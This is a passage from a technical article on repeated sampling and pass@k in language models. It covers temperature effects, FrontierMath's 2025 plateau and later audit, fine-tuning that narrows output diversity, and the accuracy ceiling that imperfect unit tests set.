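Hints for the wrong problem helped about as much as generic advice, so most of the gain depends on the concepts fitting the problem. The answer itself appeared in only 0.44% of the concepts. If the power law fitted above holds a little beyond 128 samples, plain sampling would need about 500 attempts per problem to solve 39.2% of them. The trained concepts would then help as much as a roughly fourfold increase in the number of attempts, and using them adds less than 0.3% to the computation. Training them took a lot of computation,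 however, because scoring the concept lists for a single problem required 1,024 attempts by the larger model.

The system solved 22.7% of the problems when all 128 attempts used one concept and 39.8% when they used ten, although the success rate of a single attempt stayed between 2.15% and 2.44%. Spread in p again explains the difference. A single unhelpful concept can leave a problem with almost no chance of success, while a mixture of ten evens out the chances across problems without raising their average.

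Concepts are less useful when plain sampling already works well. Labiad and colleagues also retested an earlier version of the idea on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. The earlier version's published advantage largely disappeared when they used less restrictive decoding settings for plain sampling.

### What temperature changes

Temperature is the most familiar of these settings. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) report a case where more samples at one temperature stopped helping. They ran Qwen3-4B on the 30 questions of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples produced correct answers to more questions, but when they used GPT-5 to check the reasoning, they found that these were lucky guesses. If failures had followed a power law with a = 0.3, about half would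 have disappeared over that range. This is some of the best evidence here for a real floor, although it comes from one model and only about ten unsolved questions.

Spreading the samples over 13 temperatures solved two more of the 30 questions than using the same number at a single temperature. Wu and colleagues report an average gain of 7.3 percentage points across four models and five benchmarks. They got this average by comparing about 12,300 samples at mixed temperatures with 1,024 at a single temperature, so part of the gain may come from the extra samples.

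Chance may also explain some of the differences between temperatures. On one question, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and never in 1,024 at 0.9. If the true rate were two in 1,024 at both settings, a set of 1,024 samples would contain no successes about one time in seven.

Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured the effect in much more detail, using four models, three benchmarks and typically 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate has a single peak as temperature rises. At temperature zero the model always gives the same answer, apart from technical noise, so p is either zero or one and every failure is persistent. A little randomness lets the model occasionally solve some of the questions it fails at temperature zero, but too much turns the output into nonsense.

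The best possible mix of temperatures had about a 10% advantage over any one fixed temperature for at least some values of N. Most of that advantage disappeared when Orly and colleagues chose the single temperature to suit N. They give two reasons:

- Splitting the samples has a cost. Suppose two questions have their peaks at different temperatures. Giving each temperature half of the samples pays off only if the success rate at a question's own peak is more than twice its rate at a compromise temperature.
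- For a given N, the temperature matters mainly for questions with p near 1/N. With 100 samples, raising p from 0.01 to 0.02 lifts the chance of solving a question from 63% to 87%. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.00002 lifts the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, and a question with p = 0.1 is almost certain to be solved anyway.

A plateau at one temperature therefore applies to that setting, and the model may solve a few more questions at another. But a well-chosen single temperature usually achieves most of what a mixture of temperatures could.

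### Small models with 32 attempts

Extra attempts can partly make up for a weaker model. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, gave three open-weight models 32 attempts at each of 189 command-line tasks, such as configuring a system or repairing a code repository. Two of the models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, have 9 billion parameters each, and the third, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion. The tasks came from the easier TBLite benchmark and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

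On TBLite, Tmax-9B solved 55.1% of tasks with one attempt and 84.0% with 32, while the larger GLM-5.2 went from 72.8% to 92.0%. The gap between them shrank from 17.7 percentage points to 8.0, but Tmax-9B went from having 1.65 times as many unsolved tasks as GLM-5.2 to having twice as many. The gap in percentage points has to shrink as both models approach 100%, even if the ratio of their unsolved tasks grows.

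More of the gap remained on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Tmax-9B solved 61.8% of tasks with 32 attempts, about the same as GLM-5.2 solved with one (62.3%). The best systems on the public leaderboard reach 87.4%. The software that connects a model to the command line also affects the comparison. In a separate test on TBLite, GLM-5.2 reached 84.2% per attempt with different connecting software, which matches Tmax-9B's result with 32 attempts.

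The small models were also poor at predicting which tasks they would fail. Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts at one task that GLM-5.2 completed 26 times. Before starting, it had estimated its chance of success at 88%, but 32 failures are compatible with a success rate of only up to about 9%. Across TBLite, its average estimate was 38 percentage points too high, compared with 13 for GLM-5.2.

All these coverage figures use the benchmark's own tests to identify a successful attempt. Suvarna and colleagues also had the models choose among Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts on TBLite without those tests. Qwen3.5-9B chose a correct attempt on 54.2% of tasks and GLM-5.2 on 64.6%, while perfect selection would have reached 85.0%.

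That 85.0% is slightly above the 84.0% for Tmax-9B, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B. The extra training raised the success rate of a single attempt from 42.0% to 55.1%, but it didn't increase the share of TBLite tasks the model could solve at least once in 32 attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the further-trained model still led after 32 attempts, with 61.8% against 56.2%.

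## FrontierMath: a plateau in 2025 and what became of it

In most of the maths and coding experiments above, coverage was still rising when the sampling stopped. In October 2025 a stronger model, working on much harder mathematics, seemed to stop solving new problems after a few dozen tries.

The problems came from FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI runs with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. Most answers are large integers or complicated exact expressions, so lucky guesses matter far less than on AIME.

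### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

The experiment, reported in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), consisted of 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The runs were meant to use the model's high reasoning setting, but a bug made them all use medium. The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts.

| Runs (N) | Problems solved at least once | pass@N | Gain from doubling N (percentage points) | Share of unsolved problems removed |
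|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 | 6.9% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 | 5.1% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 | 4.2% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 | 2.5% |

The share in the last column would stay constant under a power law. Here it fell by two thirds, as it would if the curve were approaching a floor. But a gap in the distribution of p would also produce this drop. If few problems had success rates around 1 in 30 and many had rates around 1 in 1,000, the curve would flatten at this point and steepen again much later.

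The gains shrank by about one percentage point per doubling. Epoch AI extended that trend, which would add half a point at the next doubling and nothing after that, and guessed that pass@N would level off somewhere below 50%. If the failure rate instead follows a power law above a floor, each gain is a constant fraction of the previous one. That fraction averaged 0.73 in these runs, and continuing at the same rate would add about four points, for a limit of 50%. The two methods roughly agree, if the trend over the first 32 runs continues. Epoch AI acknowledged that a curve that grows very slowly without limit would also fit.

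### Ten problems, 132 failures each

As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from those that no run of any model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each. All 1,000 tries failed, bringing each problem to 132 failures in a row. By the rule of three, this puts GPT-5's success rate on each problem below about 2.3%. But problems were eligible only if the first 32 tries had failed, and the 100 new tries alone give a bound of 3%.

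Success rates far below that bound can still matter. In an example from Epoch AI, a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. Then p is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and the model needs about 709 samples for an even chance of solving the problem once. Epoch AI would still count such a problem as within reach, although it would produce 132 straight failures 88% of the time. If all ten problems had been of this kind, all 1,000 fresh tries would have had a 38% chance of failing.

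Ten problems are also a small sample of the 125 that no model had solved. If about 30 of the 125 had been certain to be solved within 100 more tries, a random draw of ten would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The check therefore makes a very large number of such problems unlikely, but they could still make up as much as a tenth of the benchmark. The draw also excluded 31 problems that GPT-5 had failed but another model had solved, which were probably the ones GPT-5 was most likely to solve next.

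### Other models and a search tool

Pooling GPT-5's 32 runs with 95 runs of other models raised the number of problems solved at least once to 165, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, by model or by origin, and 140 of the 165 problems were each solved by at least two groups. GPT-5's group solved only one problem that no other group did.

ChatGPT Agent added 14 solved problems. In a single run it scored slightly lower than GPT-5 (27% against 29%), but after 16 runs it was ahead (49% against 45%). It was the only model in the pool that could search the web, and some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting an obscure result. This suggests that a different setup solved problems that resampling the other models had not. The evidence is indirect because the agent also differed from GPT-5 in other ways, and the experiment didn't test the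 same model with and without search.

A later case supports the explanation. Epoch AI's *New record* post on GPT-5.4 reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. For a problem like this, p may be close to zero without a search tool and quite high with one.

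To estimate how many of the problems all the models together could solve, Epoch AI started from the 57% already solved and added what further runs might bring: about 1 percentage point from GPT-5, 6 from ChatGPT Agent and, as a guess, 6 from all the others. The total is 70% if none of these gains overlap. If another 10% of the problems are faulty, that leaves about 20% that were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

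### Faults in 42% of the problems

The 10% allowance was far too low. In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site 量子位, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 searched for suspicious problems, which mathematicians then checked one by one. The corrected version, v2, came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the audit corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed 5. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of 50 and removed 7. In total, the audit corrected or removed 42% of the benchmark's problems.

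A problem with a wrong answer key, like the gambling question in the grade-school set, can look exactly like a persistent model failure, and a better model may fail it even more consistently.

The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records errors in two problems from January 2026. In one, the grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. In the other, the problem statement was wrong. Epoch AI corrected it and gave the problem again to every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Most still failed, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

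If several models keep giving the same rejected answer, the answer key is worth checking. Several models had answered 281718171540 to one of the public problems, which was the right answer to the problem as written, though its author had intended a different problem. But models can also agree on a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* quotes the author of one such problem, who thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption and never try to prove it. It quotes no solution to the problem.

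### Scores since 2025

Newer models passed GPT-5's plateau even before the audit. On the old version of Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%, more than GPT-5 had achieved in 32 runs. OpenAI has the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems, so leaked answers are a possible explanation. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those problems and 42% of the 53 whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have, but Epoch AI found that the difference was not statistically significant.

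On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 12, 2026). In September, 量子位 reported that OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's Tier 4 score at 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. GPT-6 Astra had also solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had once warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

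The number of Tier 4 problems that at least one model had solved rose in steps. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports the autumn 2025 count.

| Point in time | Tier 4 problems ever solved |
|---|---|
| Autumn 2025, after two runs of GPT-5 Pro | 9 of 48 |
| Just before GPT-5.2 Pro | 13 of 48 |
| After GPT-5.2 Pro | 17 of 48 |
| After GPT-5.4 | 20 of 48 |
| September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra | all (corrected version) |

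In its October 2025 post, Epoch AI had proposed checking whether future gains came from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or from new ones, which would mean new capability. In its record run on Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, of which 11 had been solved by an earlier model and 4 had not.

More samples also accounted for some of the progress. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 at its highest ordinary reasoning setting ten more times on Tier 4, and the ten runs together solved 38% of the problems, the same share GPT-5.4 Pro solved in its scored evaluation. One run solved a problem no model had solved before.

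### Three explanations for the plateau

The 125 problems that no model had solved as of October 2025 could have gone unsolved for different reasons. Some had a faulty statement, answer key or grader. Models of the time may have been able to solve others, but so rarely that no run produced a correct solution. For the rest, the models may have lacked a technique, fact or tool that the solution required.

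Epoch AI doesn't appear to have published how many of the 125 were faulty. The audit found 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and the totals allow anywhere from none to all of the 125 to be among them. If the faults were spread evenly, about 53 of the 125 would have been faulty. The real number is probably higher, since a fatal error tends to prevent a correct solution from scoring.

If every fault had made its problem impossible, a perfect model would have scored about 57% on the old version. That is also the share that all the models together had solved. This could well be a coincidence, because a model can match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the problem's author.

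Claude Fable 5's score shows that AI soon solved most of the 125 problems, in their original or corrected form. The model failed on about 37 of the 285 private problems in the corrected Tiers 1 to 3, and the audit had removed five. Even if all of these roughly 42 problems were among the 125, the model must have solved the other 80 or so. Its success on any one of them could be due to a correction, a higher success rate or a new ability.

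It is hard, even in principle, to tell whether a model lacks an ability or only rarely finds the solution. In the ten-step example, raising the reliability of each step from 50% to 90% raises p from 0.1% to 35%. A newer model could then solve the problem about one time in three without knowing any technique the older model lacked. The last Tier 4 problem looks more like a case of new ability. Jay Pantone, who wrote the problem, said in a comment reproduced by 量子位 that earlier models had always looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

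### Why the old and new scores don't compare

GPT-5's 29% and Claude Fable 5's 87% come from different versions of FrontierMath. Epoch AI notes that models rank similarly on the corrected version but score higher across the board, so part of the difference comes from the corrections. Measuring the improvement in the models alone would require running both on the same version with the same settings.

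Scores also depend on the token limit. GPT-5 scored 25% with the old standard limit and 29% with one ten times higher. The 32 runs used the higher limit, but it became standard only in November 2025, so some older published scores are low partly because they used the lower limit.

The audit undermines the estimate that 20% of the problems were out of reach, because that estimate assumed that only 10% were faulty. It affects the limits of 50% and 70% less, because they describe what the 2025 models could have scored on the old version, including its faulty problems. Later models' success doesn't refute these limits either. Testing them directly would take thousands more runs of the 2025 models on the old problems. Finding out which failures occurred because correct solutions were rare would take a similar effort on the corrected problems.

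Epoch AI has since added a test that needs no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 open problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four systems solved none. A wrong answer key can't explain those failures, though the models may be able to find some of the missing proofs with more attempts.

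## Fine-tuning that pushes success rates towards zero or one

The maths experiments so far treated the model's success rate p on each problem as fixed. Further training changes p and usually raises its average across problems. In several experiments, however, training raised p on problems the model already tended to get right but lowered it on problems the model got right only occasionally, which turns some stochastic failures into persistent ones.

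A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then fine-tune it, mostly in two ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on worked solutions written by people or another model, and each update makes the tokens of those solutions more probable. In *reinforcement learning on checkable answers*, the model writes its own solutions, a program checks the final answers, and each update makes correct solutions more probable and wrong ones less so.

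GRPO, a common version of the second method, draws a group of perhaps eight attempts per problem and scores each one against the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all eight attempts at a hard problem fail, they all equal the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At p = 0.02, all eight fail 85% of the time.

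### How pass@1 can rise while pass@16 falls

Fine-tuning tends to move probability towards the answer a model already favours. This raises the success rate if that answer is right and lowers it if it is wrong.

In a hypothetical set of 100 problems, the model favours the right answer on 60 and gives it with probability p = 0.5. On the other 40 it favours a wrong answer but still gives the right one with p = 0.2. Fine-tuning then moves p to 0.9 on the first group and 0.01 on the second.

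| Model | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass^16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 38.0% | 59.4% | 79.9% | 98.9% | 0.001% |
| After fine-tuning | 54.4% | 60.2% | 61.6% | 65.9% | 11.1% |

The second model is better for a user who receives one output, but much worse for someone who draws 16 samples and can check them, because a third of the problems are now unlikely to be solved in 16 samples. Those problems are still solvable, but each now needs 69 samples for an even chance of at least one success.

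### Success rates after supervised fine-tuning

Dang, Baek and colleagues observed this pattern in small models in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B for ten passes over 30,000 rephrased maths problems with solutions, then sampled 100 solutions to each test problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 tended to peak much earlier in training. The average failure rate fell, but more and more problems had success rates close to zero or one.

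They also measured how varied the 100 solutions to each problem were, in three ways:

- *answer diversity*, the share of final answers that are distinct;
- *operation diversity*, the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic steps;
- *semantic diversity*, the average difference in meaning between solutions, which a separate text model estimates.

All three fell as training went on, so the model was converging on a single line of reasoning for each problem as well as a single answer. The repeats use up samples that could have tried other answers. Dang and colleagues estimate that the best Gemma checkpoint would reach a pass@4 of 83% if it tried its four most probable answers once each, whereas ordinary random sampling reached 67%.

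To connect the spread of success rates with coverage, they prove an upper bound:

**pass@k ≤ 1 − [(mean failure rate)² + Var(p)]^(k/2)**

At k = 2 the bound is an equality, and the expression in brackets is the probability that two samples both fail, as in the formula for redundant software. Dang and colleagues use the bound to argue that pass@k falls because, although training lowers the mean failure rate, the variance rises enough to outweigh this benefit.

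The bound is too loose to support that explanation for larger k. In the example above, fine-tuning raises the variance from 0.02 to 0.19 and lowers pass@16 to 65.9%, but the bound on pass@16 stays at 99.9%. At large k, pass@k depends on how many problems have p close to zero, and the mean and variance don't determine that number. The bimodal histogram is better evidence for the explanation than the bound is.

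### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

Two obvious remedies recover coverage but lower pass@1. Stopping training early keeps the early model's variety, but also its lower accuracy. Sampling the late model at a higher temperature makes its outputs more varied, but makes the average attempt worse.

Dang and colleagues had more success with WiSE-FT, which averages the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of two saved copies of a model. They used one copy from after the first pass over the data and one from late in training, usually in equal parts. The averaged model recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and had a higher pass@1 than the late copy. It reduced the mean failure rate and the variance, whereas a higher temperature reduced only the variance. When a vote or a reward model chose among the samples, the averaged model did 5% to 7% better on MATH-500, a 500-problem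 subset of MATH. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

Most of these experiments used models with 0.5 or 2 billion parameters and trained them on problems similar to those in the test. A broader experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to maths, science and coding questions. In that experiment pass@k never fell, but pass@16 and pass@32 rose more slowly from early on, and averaging still helped.

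### Base models that overtake trained ones

The dispute over reinforcement learning began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning. On six sets of maths problems, the trained models did better with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them at some k in the tens or hundreds. With a 32B model on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Tests on coding and on maths problems with images gave similar results.

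Success rates changed much as in the hypothetical example. After training, more problems had success rates near one and fewer had low rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, but more had no successes. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

Yue and colleagues checked several alternative explanations:

- **Lucky guesses.** They read the base model's solutions to 25 grade-school problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the coding results, where an answer has to pass all the tests.
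- **Less random output.** Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead.
- **The choice of algorithm.** Six algorithms gave similar results. Each trained model's pass@1 remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

They conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and doesn't teach it new ones. The first claim is well supported. The second relies partly on a test of only two problems, which showed that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. A problem with no successes in 256 samples can also have a success rate of up to about 1.2%, so the trained model may still solve the missing problems occasionally.

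By contrast, a 7B model distilled from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, by training on its solutions, beat its base model at every k tested. The teacher can supply methods that the student would practically never find by sampling, much as the Japanese speech teacher supplied readings its student had not learned.

### Small k and large k

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same loss of coverage and found no consistent sign of it. The paper compared pass@k for four fine-tuned models and their starting points, with k = 1, 5 and 10, on two years of AIME and on AMC 2023, an easier competition. Coverage mostly rose along with pass@1.

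One of the four models, S1.1-7B, should be set aside because it was trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions by supervised fine-tuning. Its large gains at every k agree with what Yue and colleagues found for distillation. For the three models trained with reinforcement learning, the average gain over the nine comparisons was 3.2 points at k = 1 and only 0.2 points at k = 10. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points to 0.2. Some shrinkage is normal as both models approach 100%, but this pattern would also be expected if the two curves were about to cross.

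Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) later followed the curves much further in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and drew 256 samples per test problem. The table shows the trained model's lead over its starting point in percentage points.

| Comparison | k = 1 | k = 4 or 5 | k = 8 or 10 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
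| Hochlehnert and colleagues, average of nine | +3.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 | not run | not run |
| Chen and colleagues, MATH-500 | +13.0 | +0.8 | −1.6 | −2.5 | −3.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, AIME 2025 | +3.4 | +3.1 | +1.7 | −0.1 | −6.6 |

On AIME, a test that stopped at k = 10 would have shown only gains. The loss comes from problems with p around 1/k, so on harder problems it appears only at larger k. Differences in the range of k tested therefore explain much of the disagreement, and probably most of it on hard benchmarks.

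Noise and the choice of starting model also affect these comparisons. The 6.6-point loss on AIME is only two questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that pass@1 on small benchmarks has a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs that differ only in the random seed. They also argue that pass@k fell only where pass@1 fell, but in their own results one model, II-Thought, gained 2.5 points at k = 1 on AIME 2024 and lost 3.6 at k = 10. With so few questions, that is weak evidence either way. All three of their reinforcement-learning models started from a distilled model, whereas most of the maths comparisons by Yue and colleagues started from base models.

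### Overtraining on problems the model can already solve

Chen and colleagues explain the loss as *overtraining*. A small increase in a problem's success rate p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that increase. This factor is large when p is near zero and falls quickly towards zero as p grows. If one of eight training attempts succeeds, the obvious estimate of p is 1/8. At that rate, the probability that 256 samples all fail is about 10^(−15), so further training on that problem can't improve pass@256. It still makes the model's outputs more uniform, and this effect can spread to other problems.

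The estimate of 1/8 understates the uncertainty about p. A problem with p = 0.005 also has about a 4% chance of producing a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Chen and colleagues account for this uncertainty by averaging over the values of p compatible with the observed attempts, starting from the assumption that all values are equally likely. Problems with no success in eight attempts then have a weight of 8.73, those with one success 0.27, and all others less than 0.01.

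Over 20 passes of ordinary training on the MATH training problems, the share that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so by the end most of the training was on problems it already solved reliably. Over the last 15 passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks, Minerva and OlympiadBench, rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

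To test the explanation, Chen and colleagues trained one version of the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on both of the harder benchmarks they tested, while training only on problems with more successes tended to reduce it. The model could learn from eight failures because the scoring rule, unlike GRPO's, gives every wrong attempt a score of −1. This moves the model away from its usual wrong answers even when it has no right answer to copy.

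Their remedy, *Bayesian Boundary Gating*, weights each problem by its estimated value for coverage and skips problems with almost none. It targets k = 16 and also reduces the weight of correct attempts.

| Benchmark | Starting model, pass@1 / pass@256 | With the remedy, pass@1 / pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5% / 96.2% | 75.6% / 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5% / 78.5% | 37.1% / 78.5% |
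| Minerva | 24.4% / 80.9% | 37.1% / 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4% / 53.3% | 9.9% / 63.3% |

The remedy preserves coverage very well, but the only sizeable increase is on AIME, where the 10-point gain amounts to three questions. Its pass@1 is also somewhat lower than that of GRPO, which reached 77.5% on MATH-500 and 39.6% on OlympiadBench. Stopping after five passes instead of 20 is a compromise that takes less compute. With another training method, this raised pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 73.7% to 77.4% and lowered pass@1 from 38.5% to 36.3%. All these results come from one 7B model and one set of training problems.

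### Training that brings new problems within reach

Total coverage can fall even as a model learns to solve new problems. Chen and colleagues followed the problems that the starting model had failed 256 times and found that ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable, mostly early in training. But the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems.

Problems can enter or leave the solved group by chance, even without training. For example, a problem with a success rate of 1/256 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 256 samples. The net change in coverage is a safer measure than individual moves like these, since chance moves problems in both directions.

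By that measure, Cai and colleagues have the best evidence here that training can extend coverage. They sample each training problem up to 256 times to find those at the edge of what the model can solve. A teacher supplies solutions for 20 of these problems, and the model trains on them before reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat this cycle three times. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

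The number of test problems unsolved after 256 samples fell from 538 to 350, counting each model separately. Of the original 538, 226 became solvable, so about 38 problems that had been solved no longer were.

Some of the gain may not come from better mathematics, because the starting scores are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, got only 15.2% of MATH-500 right on one attempt. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% on the same benchmark for an older distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. A tight limit on output length or a mismatch in answer format could cause this gap. If so, training could raise coverage by teaching the model to finish its answers in the expected form.

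The method also mixes distillation with reinforcement learning, because it uses the teacher's solutions, so its results don't show that reinforcement learning alone extends coverage. Ordinary reinforcement learning averaged −0.5, but its effect varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% and lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

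The effect of longer training seems to depend on how the extra time is used. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL*, a 2025 experiment, as evidence that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, more passes over the same problems had the opposite effect.

### Where models lose their variety

Developers usually apply several kinds of training in sequence, which makes it hard to tell which one narrows the outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the stages for Olmo 3, a 7B model whose developers published a copy after each stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, from maths to story writing, and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

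| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues suspect the training data, because the Think version learned from the solutions of only two teacher models, while the Instruct version had more varied sources. This evidence is correlational, and the two training pipelines also differ in other ways. Making the Think model answer without reasoning first did not restore the variety, so the loss is in the weights, not the output format.

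Reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the diversity, but those models were much less accurate, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K against 93% for Think. Part of any loss of diversity comes from removing wrong answers, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct outputs only. Between 57% and 64% of the loss remained on maths problems, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Think scored higher than Instruct on HumanEval with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

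Variety and coverage are different quantities. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, start from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for a given number of samples k depends only on p, the chance that one sample is correct. Two models with the same p on a problem therefore have the same pass@k, even if one always repeats a single correct method and the other uses ten. Pass@k also doesn't depend on whether the wrong answers are all different or all the same, which matters a lot when the answer is chosen by vote.

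They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school problems with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on the model's own shortest correct solution, with three runs of each. The supervised method is closely related to the distillation that Asaria and colleagues used on speech models. GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers per problem by 1.30 on average, while supervised fine-tuning increased it by 0.56. Much of that difference arises because GRPO left fewer wrong answers, but its correct solutions also varied about 15% less in wording. At k = 32, coverage was practically the same, at 96.9% and 97.2%.

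This is a sound objection to using pass@k as a measure of variety. It doesn't affect the finding that training can push success rates towards zero and one, because a pass@k curve averaged over many problems does depend on how p varies between them. Rath and colleagues confirm that each trained model needs to be compared with its starting point. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, GRPO had a higher pass@1 than the other method, but it did no better than the model both started from.

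## Unit tests and reward models that pick bad candidates

Even if some of a model's samples are right, the selector may pick a wrong one. The selector is usually a test suite for code and often a reward model for other outputs. Drawing more samples can make either one choose wrongly more often.

### The ceiling set by imperfect tests

A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a test suite passes every correct program, but also passes a wrong program with probability f, because none of its inputs happens to expose the bug. A model writes programs for one task, each correct with probability p, and the system returns the first program that passes. For each attempt:

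1. The program is correct and passes with probability p.
2. The program is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p) × f.
3. So some program, right or wrong, passes with probability p + (1 − p) × f.

Dividing the first probability by the third gives the ceiling:

**chance that an accepted program is correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)**

This formula doesn't depend on the number of samples. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.05, the result is 0.1/0.145, or 69%. More attempts make it nearly certain that some program passes, but 31% of the accepted programs are wrong whether the system allows ten attempts or ten thousand.

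| Success rate of a single attempt | Ceiling if 5% of wrong programs pass | Ceiling if 1% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 69% | 92% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |

Passing the tests multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, where f is the fraction of wrong programs that pass. A program that passes the same test suite is therefore much less likely to be correct on a hard task than on an easy one. If only 10% of sampled programs are correct (p = 0.1), f must be about 0.6% for a passing program to have a 95% chance of being correct.

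The formula assumes that the tests are the only information available. If several programs pass, a system could also compare their outputs, but that adds a second selector with errors of its own.

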